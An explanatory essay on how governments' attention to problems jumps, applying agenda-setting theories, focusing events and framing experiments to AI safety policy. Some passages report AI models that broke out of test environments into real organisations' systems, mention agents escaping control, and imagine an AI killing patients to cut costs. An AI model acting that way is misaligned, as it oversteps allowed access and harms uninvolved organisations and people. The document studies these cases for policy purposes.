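A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. Because of the fourth power, extreme changes count for a great deal. If 100 budget lines all change by 10 per cent, half of them up and half down, the kurtosis is 1. If 98 stay the same while one rises and one falls by 71 per cent, the standard deviation is still 10 but the kurtosis is 50. A single freak year can therefore distort the measure, so Baumgartner and colleagues prefer a steadier version, L-kurtosis, which is about 0.12 for a bell curve. They calculated both for 32 series of data from the United States, Denmark and Belgium. Some of the American results were:

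| American series | Kurtosis | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, for comparison | 3 | 0.12 |
| Presidential election results | 8.24 | 0.25 |
| New York Times stories | 26.87 | 0.28 |
| Bills introduced in the House | 12.66 | 0.21 |
| House hearings | 26.89 | 0.33 |
| Senate hearings | 34.21 | 0.27 |
| Executive orders | 12.17 | 0.25 |
| Laws | 21.02 | 0.25 |
| Budgets, by spending category | 66.47 | 0.48 |

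All 32 series had a kurtosis above 3. Budgets jumped most in every country, with an L-kurtosis of 0.43 to 0.49 in Denmark and 0.64 in Belgium. The earlier essays describe the same pattern in American budgets for 60 kinds of spending between 1947 and 2003, and list studies that found it in American states, Texas school districts, Britain, Germany and France. In France, where the records go back to 1820, the pattern remained when researchers left out periods of war and occupation.

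In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) compared several Western democracies and found that budget changes follow a power law, meaning that each doubling in the size of a change makes it rarer by the same factor. If that factor is four, changes above 80 per cent are a quarter as common as changes above 40 per cent. Under a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 per cent, they would be about 1/700 as common. But Fatke, in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, cautions that L-kurtosis identifies fat tails in general (more extreme changes than a bell curve predicts) and does not clearly show which curve fits best. The evidence for fat tails is therefore stronger than the evidence for a power law.

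### Is friction the cause?

If friction causes the jumps, they should become more extreme as an issue moves from the outside world towards a final decision. It is easier to write a news story or hold a hearing than to pass a law. Budgets should have the most extreme jumps, because many people have to agree on them through long procedures. Comparing these stages is more informative than a comparison with the bell curve alone, because the series within a country all respond to the same events.

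The results support the prediction only in part. Budgets have the highest scores by far, as expected. But American laws have lower scores than hearings on both measures, although passing a law is much harder than holding a hearing. On L-kurtosis, the measure the researchers prefer, the American average is 0.26 for elections and press coverage and also 0.26 for the steps between them and the budget, so there is no rise until the budget. In Denmark and Belgium, scores rise modestly before that point.

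Executive orders fit better. An American president can issue one alone, while in Belgium the whole cabinet has to adopt it. The Belgian L-kurtosis is higher, at 0.32 compared with 0.25 for the American orders. The comparison is good in principle, but the Belgian series has only about ten yearly changes per topic.

Fat tails can also appear without any threshold. Suppose that nine out of ten topics are calm and one is volatile, with standard deviations of 5 and 50 per cent, and that each follows a bell curve. Combining them gives a kurtosis of about 25, close to the figure for House hearings. Budgets are especially hard to compare with the other series, because researchers divide them into 62 spending categories instead of 19 topics and measure them in dollars. These differences may explain some of the gap.

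Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that friction only partly explains jumps in attention, because press coverage also jumps even though editors can easily change subject. Attention may also spread by imitation, when each newspaper or committee takes up an issue because others have. They call this a cascade and compare it to a bubble in a financial market.

Friction and cascades can produce the same chart of government attention, but safety evidence plays a different role in each. If friction is the cause, a report in month three adds to the pressure that later produces a response. In a cascade, officials may be reacting mostly to one another, and the report may have contributed nothing.

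Some evidence suggests that governments can reduce the jumps. The 2006 essays cite research in which school systems with more bureaucracy were better at adjusting spending to financial conditions, perhaps because they were better at collecting and processing information. American states with stronger governors also had less extreme budget changes. A government with an institute that regularly tests AI models might likewise respond earlier and in smaller steps, although neither study examined a technology or a risk of this kind.

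### Oil hearings before and after 1973

The energy crisis of the 1970s shows one jump more clearly. In October 1973 members of OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, began cutting production and raising prices, and soon banned shipments to the United States. Whitford (2015), in *Estimation of Several Political Action Effects of Energy Prices*, counted congressional hearings on oil and gas from 1945 onwards. The Senate's average rose from 4.0 hearings a year before 1973 to 15.1 from then on, and the House's rose from 3.4 to 20.6. Neither chamber had held a hearing on energy conservation before 1973.

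As early as 1970, President Nixon and his advisers saw that the country might face a serious loss of oil supplies. The head of the president's Oil Policy Committee thought the country could depend on insecure sources by 1975, and another official told Congress that the Middle East was undependable. These warnings were correct, but the number of hearings rose only when the crisis came. This resembles the threshold government, except that nobody can tell how much the earlier warnings added to the response.

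Whitford also found that past oil prices helped to predict the number of hearings on both oil and conservation between 1972 and 2004. However, the series covers only 33 years, and prediction does not establish a cause. The comparison of averages uses counts rather than shares of all hearings, so any general growth in hearings would account for some of the increase.

The change was much less clear in legislation. Congress passed about 0.3 oil and gas laws per year before 1973 and about one per year afterwards, a difference that could have been due to chance. Conservation laws peaked about fifteen years after the first crisis. A researcher who measured uptake by hearings would have seen an enormous effect that might not have appeared in a count of laws.

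These results fit a more general finding by Baumgartner and colleagues that, in the United States, the public's priorities show up more clearly in the early stages of policymaking, such as hearings, than in the later ones. A sudden increase in hearings on AI would therefore be a sign of attention, but a poor guide to whether a law will follow.

### Downs and the public's boredom

An older theory puts more emphasis on how attention ends. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, asked why Americans had suddenly become so interested in the environment, and how long it would last. He argued that public alarm about most domestic "crises" follows a regular cycle of rising interest and growing boredom, and does not closely track real conditions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists his five stages, and Cahn summarises what happens in each:

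1. Pre-problem: experts and advocates recognise a problem that most people ignore.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm: a crisis brings it to the public's attention.
3. Realising the cost: people learn what a solution would require, and their support weakens.
4. Gradual decline: intense interest fades.
5. Post-problem: the issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals.

Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015) describe the stages of attention as the best-known part of Downs's model. Baumgartner and Jones drew on that model for their own theory, punctuated equilibrium. Downs was mainly interested in the public, whose attention can fall even if the danger has not changed, while Baumgartner and Jones explain what governments do, including why they may do nothing while a problem gets worse. Downs also expected attention to pass through its stages in a set order, whereas punctuated equilibrium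 has no fixed order of stages.

Downs's theory suggests that interest in AI would fall when voters and companies learned what safety rules cost, even if test results were getting worse. Baumgartner and Jones's theory suggests looking at whether the burst of attention had created an agency, a budget or a legal duty that could continue without public interest.

These expectations are compatible. The crime measures stopped moving together after 1968, as Downs might have expected once the public grew bored, but by then Congress had passed its law and was raising spending. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* similarly reports that organisational activity was busiest during the peak of public concern or immediately afterwards. If AI follows this pattern, officials may do their most important work just as journalists conclude that the issue is over.

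Events can also change what people discuss within an issue without starting a new cycle. Greene and Cross (2016), in *Exploring the Political Agenda of the European Parliament*, used software to sort 210,247 speeches from 1999 to 2014 by topic. In late 2008, speeches on climate change featured words such as "energy", "package" and "renewable". A year later, when governments met at a climate summit in Copenhagen, "Copenhagen" and "summit" had become prominent. A count of climate speeches would not have shown this change.

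### No date and no direction

Critics object that punctuated equilibrium describes how policy changes over time but cannot predict when the next burst will come or what it will change. The theory may seem impossible to disprove, because it fits both long calm and sudden change. It also gives an organisation little help in deciding whether to publish a report in March or September.

Baumgartner and colleagues accept that nobody can predict when a particular burst will happen or how it will turn out, but they argue that the theory makes predictions about the whole system. Large changes should be under way in some policy area almost all the time, and the sizes of changes should follow the expected pattern. Forecasts based on steady trends will work during calm periods and fail whenever a burst occurs. The theory can also be tested, because it would count against the theory if the sizes of changes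 in hearings or budgets followed a bell curve. They concede that the theory has become vaguer and more like a general framework as researchers have applied it to more subjects.

This is a reasonable defence of the theory as science. Geologists can estimate how often large earthquakes occur without predicting the day of the next one. But policy bursts also have a political direction, which earthquakes lack. In 1973 Congress responded to the oil crisis with price controls, which lasted eight years and weakened consumers' incentive to save energy. More attention had produced a large intervention, but not the one conservation advocates wanted.

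Moving an issue to a higher body can also backfire. In Europe, groups defending immigrants' rights won cases in national courts, and their opponents then used the European Union to weaken those victories. AI researchers who get their warnings to a president or prime minister face the same risk, because a leader who accepts that AI is powerful may decide to help companies build it before a rival country does instead of restraining them.

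Elections don't reliably predict when government attention will jump either. Baumgartner and colleagues cite a study of the Queen's Speech, in which British governments announce their plans for the coming year. The study found that only six of the 27 largest shifts in priorities came in a new government's first year.

### What a test on AI would need

The data in the three-country comparison end around 2003, so they cannot show whether attention to AI follows the same pattern. Newer studies may have fitted these distributions to AI hearings or bills, but this has not been checked.

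Such a study would be difficult because the argument for expecting a bell curve relies on combining many unrelated problems. Baumgartner and colleagues warn that it does not apply to one policy area or to a short period. Five years of AI hearings would also give only four yearly changes. The kurtosis of four numbers cannot exceed about 2.3, and a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, so even the largest jump would score below a bell curve. Monthly counts would provide more changes, but a percentage change from a month with no hearings is undefined.

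A better approach would be to calculate the changes for every subject and see where AI falls among them. The 19 broad topics would be too coarse, because they would group hearings on AI with hearings on other subjects. Software like Greene and Cross's is better at finding small topics. Researchers would still have to be careful with early percentage increases, since going from one hearing to four is a rise of 300 per cent.

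Researchers could not tell from a jump alone, even a clear one, whether friction or imitation had caused it. They would need dated records showing which safety reports officials had received before the jump and whether officials used them when they finally acted.

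## Policy windows and the timing of research

A government that suddenly pays attention to a problem rarely has time to invent a remedy before its attention moves on. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, studied how federal officials chose among health and transport problems. In a 1984 book, he argued that the timing of policy depends on three things that develop separately and only occasionally come together.

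### Problems, proposals and politics

*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes the three streams in Kingdon's account of policymaking. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to see as the government's responsibility, often because of an accident or complaints about an existing programme. In the policy stream, specialists draft proposals and work out whether they are practical. The politics stream includes elections, lobbying, the public mood and changes of personnel. When conditions in all three streams favour the same measure, a policy window opens, and for a short time the measure has a real chance of being adopted.

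Suppose a researcher has spent two years drafting a rule that would make AI developers report serious incidents to a federal agency, and hardly anyone has read it. Then an AI agent shuts down a hospital's appointment system, and the relevant Senate committee gets a new chair who wants to make a name in technology policy. The researcher phones the chair's staff that week and offers a two-page version of the rule, with a paragraph on how earlier incident reports could have warned the hospital. Kingdon would call her a policy entrepreneur, because she puts her own effort into connecting a proposal to a problem. She did not write the rule with hospitals in mind, and she could have attached it to a scandal about chatbots and children if that had come first. Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process* describes this as a normal way for advocates to work.

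Policy windows close for ordinary reasons. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, summarising Kingdon's book, lists several: the problem seems to have gone away, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, people decide the effort is going nowhere, or no single proposal emerges. A crisis might pass in three days if, for example, a hospital restores its system. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), most windows for major change close before anyone can use them, because attention has moved to another problem. They conclude that solutions may have to exist before officials start looking for them. Their "most" is a judgement rather than a count, since windows that close unused leave few records.

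Policy windows are hard to identify until a law has passed, so critics ask whether Kingdon's account can be tested. Signé describes the signs that Cairney and Zahariadis suggest checking beforehand, such as a sudden change in a social statistic, a proposal that officials can afford, and weak organised opposition. A researcher could score a bill on these signs in January and check in December whether the score predicted the outcome.

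Later scholars also separated getting an issue onto the agenda from getting a decision on it. In Herweg and colleagues' version, which Signé summarises, entrepreneurs join a problem to a proposal during an "agenda window", and politicians bargain over votes and vetoes during a later "decision window". Øvald (2024) adds that the agenda window usually produces only a commitment to act. The researcher's hospital story might be enough to win that commitment, but during the bargaining she would be more likely to need a cost estimate and precise legal wording.

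### Which events change the agenda

Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, studied the events that open policy windows by comparing earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*. He defines a focusing event as a sudden, rare event that is harmful or a sign of greater harm to come, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. This last condition matters because the specialists who normally handle the subject get no chance to settle it quietly before the public hears of it.

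Birkland's main finding is that disasters do not automatically open policy windows. According to Signé, their effect depends on how interested the public already was, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to use the event. In the years Birkland studied, an organised community of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to press Congress for safer construction. Hurricanes also destroy buildings, but there was no comparable group for them, and Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims.

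Clear harm also helps open a policy window. An oil spill coats birds and beaches, and people can see which ship it came from. The harm from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was less clear, and the two sides of the nuclear power debate argued for years about whether the radiation had hurt anyone.

Groups that benefit from existing policy also react to events, usually by arguing that the event was a one-off or that critics have exaggerated it. The two sides therefore dispute what the event means, and the better-organised side has an advantage.

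### What ChatGPT revealed, and to whom

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, met most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden and unusual, and officials could try it on the same day as everyone else. It met the harm criterion less well, because it had not injured anyone when it became famous. It could only be a sign of future harm, and many people saw it as a sign of useful products.

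In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful AI systems for six months. In May, Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, called the alarm about generative AI a "tech panic" and asked policymakers to pause new AI legislation instead.

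The public's interest seems to have reached Congress. Signé reports that Schiff (2024) found that attention to AI on social media tended to come before attention from American policymakers. This held for AI in general and for its economic effects, but public discussion of AI ethics did not have the same influence. Legislators may have picked out the signals that matched their existing priorities.

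The companies that make AI may have gained the most. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, call ChatGPT's release a focusing event that sped up the concentration of power in large technology companies. Kingdon's entrepreneurs usually have to wait for a window, but Khanal and colleagues argue that these companies can act in every stream at once. Signé gives examples of how. A company can steer attention towards some problems, such as how to regulate generative AI, and away from others, such as AI ethics. It can also present its own products as the solution and pay for lobbying and research. In *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026), the same three scholars call such companies "super policy entrepreneurs".

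Companies and governments have clashed less than expected, according to *Big Tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules*, an August 2026 article from the National University of Singapore. Taeihagh says in the article that the two have moved towards "symbiosis" because governments want the tools for their own work and only a few companies control the leading models. But public backlash can still block companies, according to the article.

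Their argument explains how an event could alarm the public without weakening the companies responsible for it. It is harder to show that the policy window itself increased the companies' power. ChatGPT also brought in customers and investors, so the companies might have become just as influential if no government had held a hearing about it. The companies also did not always want the same rules.

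### Britain changes course in 2023

Britain is a clearer case of a government changing its approach. In March 2023 it published a white paper, a formal statement of policy, that promised a "pro-innovation" approach. Existing regulators would apply general principles to AI, and the government would not introduce a new AI law for the time being. By November the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, had hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and announced the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute.

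Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, attributes the shift to ideas. She argues that the releases of late 2022 and early 2023 created widespread concern about "existential threats", meaning threats to humanity's survival. In her view, the government changed its approach because policymakers perceived a crisis and AI was framed as a threat to humanity.

In Kingdon's problem stream, the concern was now the most advanced models, which the white paper had not singled out for special rules. In the policy stream, an institute to test models would cost little, and no company had much reason to oppose it. In the politics stream, Sunak wanted Britain to lead on technology, and a summit let him do that within months. A licensing law would have addressed the same fears, but it would have taken time in Parliament and meant a fight with the industry.

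Cheung's explanation is plausible, though a single case is not enough to separate the effect of the frame from that of Sunak's own interests. Another prime minister who heard the same warnings might have left them to the regulators. The shift also did not lead to legislation. Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but by September 2026 its government had not introduced a bill. Øvald's version of the theory would predict this pattern of a commitment made in an agenda window and no decision afterwards.

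Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* examines Britain's summit alongside work by the G7 group of large economies and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and calls these the first international initiatives devoted to generative AI. None of these initiatives could impose binding rules on developers.

### Was the window too small?

Two years after ChatGPT's release, Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, concluded in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that the policy window had been too small for what safety advocates attempted. By then, California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on the largest developers, and President Biden's executive order on AI was in danger. The European Union had passed its AI Act, but Leicht doubted its reach and thought it had used up political goodwill. He counted Britain as an exception.

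He thought the main harms to advocates were lost credibility and a better-organised opposition. To justify strict rules for systems that did not yet exist, advocates had to describe vivid dangers, and the careful qualifications in their reports were left out of short meetings and press coverage. Some officials came away believing that AI-designed pathogens were a more urgent risk than the evidence supported. When later studies suggested that the risk was limited for the time being, the advocates lost trust. Opposition grew because companies feel the burden of a rule immediately, while nobody notices a disaster it prevents years later. The opponents of SB 1047 now know one another and which arguments work.

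Leicht would have used the window to build and protect government institutes. An institute attracts little opposition when it is founded, and its advice is influential when the next window opens.

Later events support some of this. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In Britain, the institute did what Leicht hoped. It was more than two years old when Claude Mythos appeared in April 2026, and ministers acted on the institute's findings within weeks.

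After vetoing SB 1047, California's governor asked a group of experts for advice. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower law that drew on their report and requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The failed attempt gave opponents practice, but it also produced a commitment that became law a year later. In Europe, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the part that safety advocates had pushed for, began to apply in August 2025, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

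The technology also arrived sooner than the word "premature" suggests. Leicht's examples of systems that did not yet exist included models that could assist large cyberattacks and agents that could escape their users' control. Within a year Anthropic had disrupted a hacking campaign in which an AI agent did most of the work, and by the summer of 2026 agents had broken into the systems of real organisations during tests. A law often takes two years to draft, pass and bring into force, so a bill from 2024 was about on time, although Leicht could reply that voters and legislators had no way of knowing this at the time.

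### The dispute over warning shots

Leicht's advice to wait assumes that AI will cause medium-sized harms before extreme ones, and he says his argument is weaker if it does not. AI safety researchers call these earlier harms warning shots, meaning accidents or misuse bad enough to alarm people and early enough to leave time to prevent something worse.

Many of them expect a warning shot to produce the action that reports have failed to produce. *Warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the psychological case. Its author knew that a bad diet was risky and ignored the risk until a routine blood test showed high triglycerides, then changed habits almost at once. Nothing about the danger was new except the number. Governments may be similar, because acting after an accident is easier to defend to voters than acting on a forecast. To get from there to effective AI policy,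 however, four more things have to be true:

1. AI causes a serious accident before it causes an irreversible one.
2. People recognise that AI caused it.
3. They conclude that AI development needs restraint.
4. Enough time is left for restraint to work.

The blood test had all four advantages. The result belonged to one person, nobody disputed its meaning, and the doctor's advice was already known.

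The other side argues that people will not automatically understand what an accident means. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025), the founder of the campaign group PauseAI US says she thinks an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it has decided that this would minimise cost and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames a software update, and most people have stopped following the story by the time investigators find the real cause. Elmore also describes her own response to ChatGPT, which convinced her at once and led her to leave her job in another field. She credits this mostly to the years she had already spent thinking about whether machines could learn language.

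Elmore's premise has some support from Kingdon's own research. Mowl's summary of that research reports that policymakers' personal experiences and powerful public symbols mostly reinforced concerns they already had. But Elmore's argument is hard to disprove, because whenever an event fails to move people, she can say that nobody had prepared them. ChatGPT also shows that preparation can lead in different directions, since someone who had waited years for a better writing assistant was ready for it too.

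A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, develops the objection by listing the conditions for an effective warning shot. The event must be likely, early enough, shocking, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it and become hostile to further AI development, and a well-developed policy must be available. The post finds that every case it examines might not meet some of these conditions. Investigators might never establish that AI helped to design a pathogen, since scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from. An attack on a power grid might lead governments to buy more AI for defence. In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, and nobody had confirmed whether the attackers used AI.

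The checklist may be too strict for some purposes. It was written by safety researchers who want a halt to the most advanced AI development, so a response counts as a success only if it restrains AI. A government that responded to an attack by requiring incident reports would fail this test but satisfy many other safety researchers.

### What past disasters produced

Past disasters give each side something. The table compares four of them.

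| Event | Was the cause clear? | Was a response ready? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 1 fire, 1967 | Yes, after an investigation | Yes, NASA could redesign its own spacecraft | Six of the seven spacecraft later sent to land on the Moon did so |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill, 1989 | Yes | Yes, Congress had debated bills since the 1970s | A federal oil pollution law in 1990 |
| Colonial Pipeline cyberattack, 2021 | Yes | Partly, officials were already drafting an order on cybersecurity | The order within days, and the first compulsory cyber rules for pipelines within three weeks |
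| COVID-19 pandemic | No, its origin is still disputed | Yes, experts had recommended stockpiles and better monitoring | A vast emergency response, but little lasting prevention |

The first three cases support the hope that a visible accident leads to action, but in each case people had already prepared the action or had the authority to take it. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds the example of American air safety, where the authorities investigate every crash exhaustively and fatal accidents now occur less than once per 20 million flight hours. This works because investigators can find out why a plane crashed. The page expresses doubt that AI developers understand their systems well enough to learn from accidents this way.

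COVID-19 shows that neither a large disaster nor ready proposals guarantee prevention. It killed more than 15 million people, and proposals were already available. Preparation may be necessary but not sufficient, or governments may have been too busy with the emergency to work on preventing the next one.

The attention an incident gets also depends less on the damage than on who experiences it. The attack on Colonial Pipeline never reached the equipment that controlled the pipeline, but the company shut the line down as a precaution and Americans queued for petrol. A 2015 attack that cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours was technically more impressive, but few people abroad remember it unless they work in security. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* takes this as evidence that disruption to everyday life gets attention. The comparison is not quite fair, because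 Americans would probably have paid more attention to a power cut in their own country.

The table covers only a few famous cases and omits forgotten disasters, so it probably overstates how often disasters lead to action. It still suggests that the first side's third premise is the weakest. The Mythos tests led British ministers to ask for better cyber defence, which had already been proposed, and not for restraint on AI development.

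### Choosing when to publish

Publishing early gives officials time to absorb an idea before they need it. If Elmore is right, they can make sense of a later event because they already know the idea. Putting a finished report online also takes little effort. The main risk is to the researcher's reputation. If she describes a danger in 2026 that appears in 2029, people may spend three years believing she was wrong, as happened to some of those who warned about pathogens. She can reduce this risk by stating what would have to happen before the danger begins, such as a model becoming able to complete a particular test. Early publication also gives opponents time to prepare, and officials may forget the report unless somebody keeps bringing it up.

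Policy windows are short, so it helps to have a brief ready. A study that takes nine months is no use if officials lose interest after two, but a two-page brief written in advance can reach a committee the next morning. One commenter on Elmore's essay recommended keeping proposals in reserve and saving credibility for such moments. However, briefs about AI go out of date quickly. At the four-month doubling time that British ministers gave in April 2026, a brief based on year-old tests would be badly wrong. Someone has to update it every few months for an event that may never come or may differ from the one it describes. Researchers may also be tempted to force an event to fit the proposal, and officials who notice will trust the next brief less. A researcher who has found a dangerous flaw should not hold back the finding itself, even if she holds back the brief, because the people exposed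 to the flaw need to know now.

Researchers who follow the legislative calendar can avoid much of the guesswork about when evidence will be useful. Budgets, hearings and elections have dates, and Congress passes a defence policy bill almost every year, to which sponsors often try to attach stalled proposals. Evidence that arrives while staff are writing a clause can change its wording, but by then other people have decided what problem the bill should address. A researcher who thinks a bill on deepfakes misses the larger danger will still be asked about deepfakes. Lobbyists also know the dates and usually have more staff, and the bill may die in committee after she has spent half the year on it.

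These choices suit different organisations. A university group without contacts in government would gain little from an unrequested brief, so it might publish early and make sure that better-connected organisations know about the work. A think tank that speaks to committee staff every week can keep a brief current and use it within a day. Specialists in drafting law are most useful once a bill exists. An organisation with contacts in government but only one spare researcher should probably prepare the brief first, because a brief has to arrive before the window closes, while a report can still influence later decisions.

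## Frames, stories and messengers

A well-timed brief can still fail because of its wording or its sender. Suppose a researcher wants to tell a legislator about the three break-ins Anthropic found when it reviewed its test runs. She could present the finding in at least three ways.

| Form | How it might read |
|---|---|
| Expert information | A developer reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its AI models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, or about one in 47,000. This counts only the cases that reviewers detected. |
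| Story | An AI model was doing a hacking exercise that should have stayed inside a test environment. Someone had set the test up wrongly, and the model broke into the systems of an organisation that had nothing to do with it. |
| Frame | America cannot beat China in AI with models that its own companies cannot contain. |

Expert information gives the size of the finding and its limits. A story describes events in order, with someone who acts and someone who suffers, which makes it easier to remember than expert information. The story here also leaves out the 141,000. A frame stresses one aspect of the finding and so suggests what kind of problem it is. If the researcher had written instead that companies were exposing the public to risks without its consent, she would have turned a question of national strength into one of ethics.

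She can use either frame with either the statistic or the story. An experiment can show which of these choices legislators respond to only if it varies the frame separately from the form of evidence.

### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, ran an experiment with a leading American think tank on AI. In late 2021 they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, covering almost every state legislator in the country, and randomly assigned each office one of six messages. Each message combined one of three strategies with one of two frames. The strategies were a story, expert information with a fact sheet, and a control with only some background on the think tank and a link to its website. The frames were economic and geopolitical competition, and AI's social and ethical effects. One story described the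 growing rivalry between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

Each email invited the legislator to a webinar in December 2021. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the fact sheet or story, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. They had registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose the measure with the most favorable result afterwards.

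Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the control, and stories raised it by 34 per cent. In an article for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff give the figure for stories as 30 per cent. They conclude that stories worked about as well as expert information, which surprised them because AI is technical and governments spend heavily on expert advice about it.

The ethics and competition frames also did equally well, among both Republicans and Democrats. Every email used one of the two, so the experiment did not test whether either frame works better than no frame. It also left out the frame that many safety researchers care about most, that people could lose control of advanced AI. A story about human extinction cannot describe something that has already happened to a named person, as a story about a wrongful arrest can.

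Offices in well-resourced legislatures engaged more with the emails, as did offices in states with less experience of AI policy. Schiff and Schiff point out that this is a problem for senders, because the legislatures with the least staff probably need outside information most but were the least likely to open it.

### How much is 28 per cent?

Both increases are relative, so their practical size depends on the share of control-group offices that engaged, which Schiff and Schiff's abstract does not give. The table shows what the increases would mean at three invented rates.

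| Engaged offices per 1,000 in the control group | With expert information | With a story | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26 | 27 | 0.6 and 0.7 |
| 100 | 128 | 134 | 2.8 and 3.4 |
| 200 | 256 | 268 | 5.6 and 6.8 |

Most people ignore most unrequested emails, so the last row is probably too optimistic. In the first row, a think tank that wrote to 1,000 offices would gain six or seven readers by choosing its words well. That may still be worth doing, since writing a better email takes almost no extra work, but the gain is much smaller than a reader might expect from "28 per cent".

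The table also shows why the gap between 28 and 34 per cent is weak evidence that stories work better than expert information. If the offices were split evenly, about 2,400 received each strategy. At a control rate of 10 per cent, stories would have succeeded with about 15 more offices than expert information, and chance alone would often produce a difference of that size.

A click is also weak evidence of uptake. It shows only that someone in the office, or possibly its security software, opened a page. That person may have been an intern who closed it without reading it. On the ladder that Landry and colleagues used for Canadian research, a click falls between receiving a finding and reading it, well below citing it or acting on it. Attending a webinar takes more effort, but the measure of engagement combines attendance with clicks.

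The control group also received a less interesting link, to a think tank's website rather than a story about a wrongful arrest, so part of the increase may show only that people prefer interesting links. Schiff and Schiff describe their subject as gaining policymakers' attention, and the experiment is good evidence about that, but it did not test whether anyone's view of AI changed.

### Stories that worked, and stories that backfired

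Researchers in other fields have found that legislators' response to an email depends on whose story it tells. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials on addiction policy, each with 5,946 to 11,212 emails to legislators. In the first two, legislators clicked on a fact sheet significantly more often when the sender described her own experience of substance use or her reasons for studying it. In later trials, stories about somebody else did not increase clicks and sometimes reduced them. An AI researcher might therefore do better to explain in two sentences why she started testing models than to tell a victim's story.

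Stories can also lower support for a policy. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found this in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, which tested messages about public investment in childcare on state legislators. One possible reason is that a legislator who hears about a struggling family can blame the family's choices, which she can't do when she reads a table of childcare costs.

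Experiments on the public have had mixed results too. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) is more relevant to AI than the childcare study because it tested stories about a problem whose worst effects lie ahead. In the experiment, 1,654 parents read either a factual climate report or a letter from an imagined person in the future, which was personalised for some parents. Neither kind of letter made parents significantly more likely than the factual report did to support any of the eight climate policies they were asked about, or to give to an environmental charity.

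*The As-If Machine* (2026) is more hopeful, claiming in its subtitle that personalised stories make distant policy risks feel close. In one of its studies, 333 Americans spent about six minutes working with an AI system to write a story in which they had to wait 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. Others read a moving story about a girl cured of cancer, or wrote with the same system about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The researchers were right to measure attitudes to policy separately from how close the issue felt, because a person can feel a danger vividly and still oppose the proposed remedy.

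None of these experiments on the public involved legislators, who have staff, party leaders and voters to consider. Together with the emails, they suggest that a story will usually get a busy person to look at something but can't be relied on to change what she supports.

### Ethics in the introduction, growth in the proposals

A frame can also succeed in speeches and reports without affecting what the government proposes. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) recorded the problems, solutions, frames and events in each of 63 strategic documents on AI that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020. He wanted to know whether AI policy still followed the traditional approach to technology, which relies on experts and aims at growth and national strength, or a newer one that gives more weight to social aims and public participation.

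The documents gave ethics a lot of attention, perhaps more than any earlier technology policy had. But most of the events and statistics they cited concerned the economy or rival countries, and so did most of their proposals, such as more research funding, better access to data and a larger technical workforce. When they discussed an ethical problem at length, they often turned it into an economic one. For example, they called for trustworthy AI partly because consumers would be more willing to buy it. They also called almost everywhere for public participation, but most of their concrete recommendations named experts from industry or government.

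Schiff tentatively suggests that officials found privacy easier to deal with because engineers could propose technical fixes for it, whereas reducing inequality had no such fix and conflicted with what many Americans consider the government's job. Another possible explanation is that a document covering the whole government could make broad ethical statements, which individual agencies then interpreted through their usual rules and habits.

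For AI safety, this suggests that getting the word "safety" into a national strategy is a small gain. Researchers who want more should bring a proposal that an existing agency can carry out. Schiff likewise thinks advocates who can turn ethical concerns into concrete solutions may find a willing audience.

### Does Congress follow the public?

Any public worries about AI might reach Congress without help from think tanks. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested this with Twitter messages posted between 2017 and 2019 and with New York Times articles. Software identified which messages used each of three frames.

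| Messages or articles about AI | Total | Ethics | Innovation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 4,895,518 | 5% | 19% | 4% |
| Congress | 1,477 | 28% | 28% | 13% |
| New York Times | 5,773 | 68% | 90% | 69% |

An article can use several frames, which explains the newspaper's high percentages. Members of Congress mentioned ethics and innovation equally often, and competition less than half as often.

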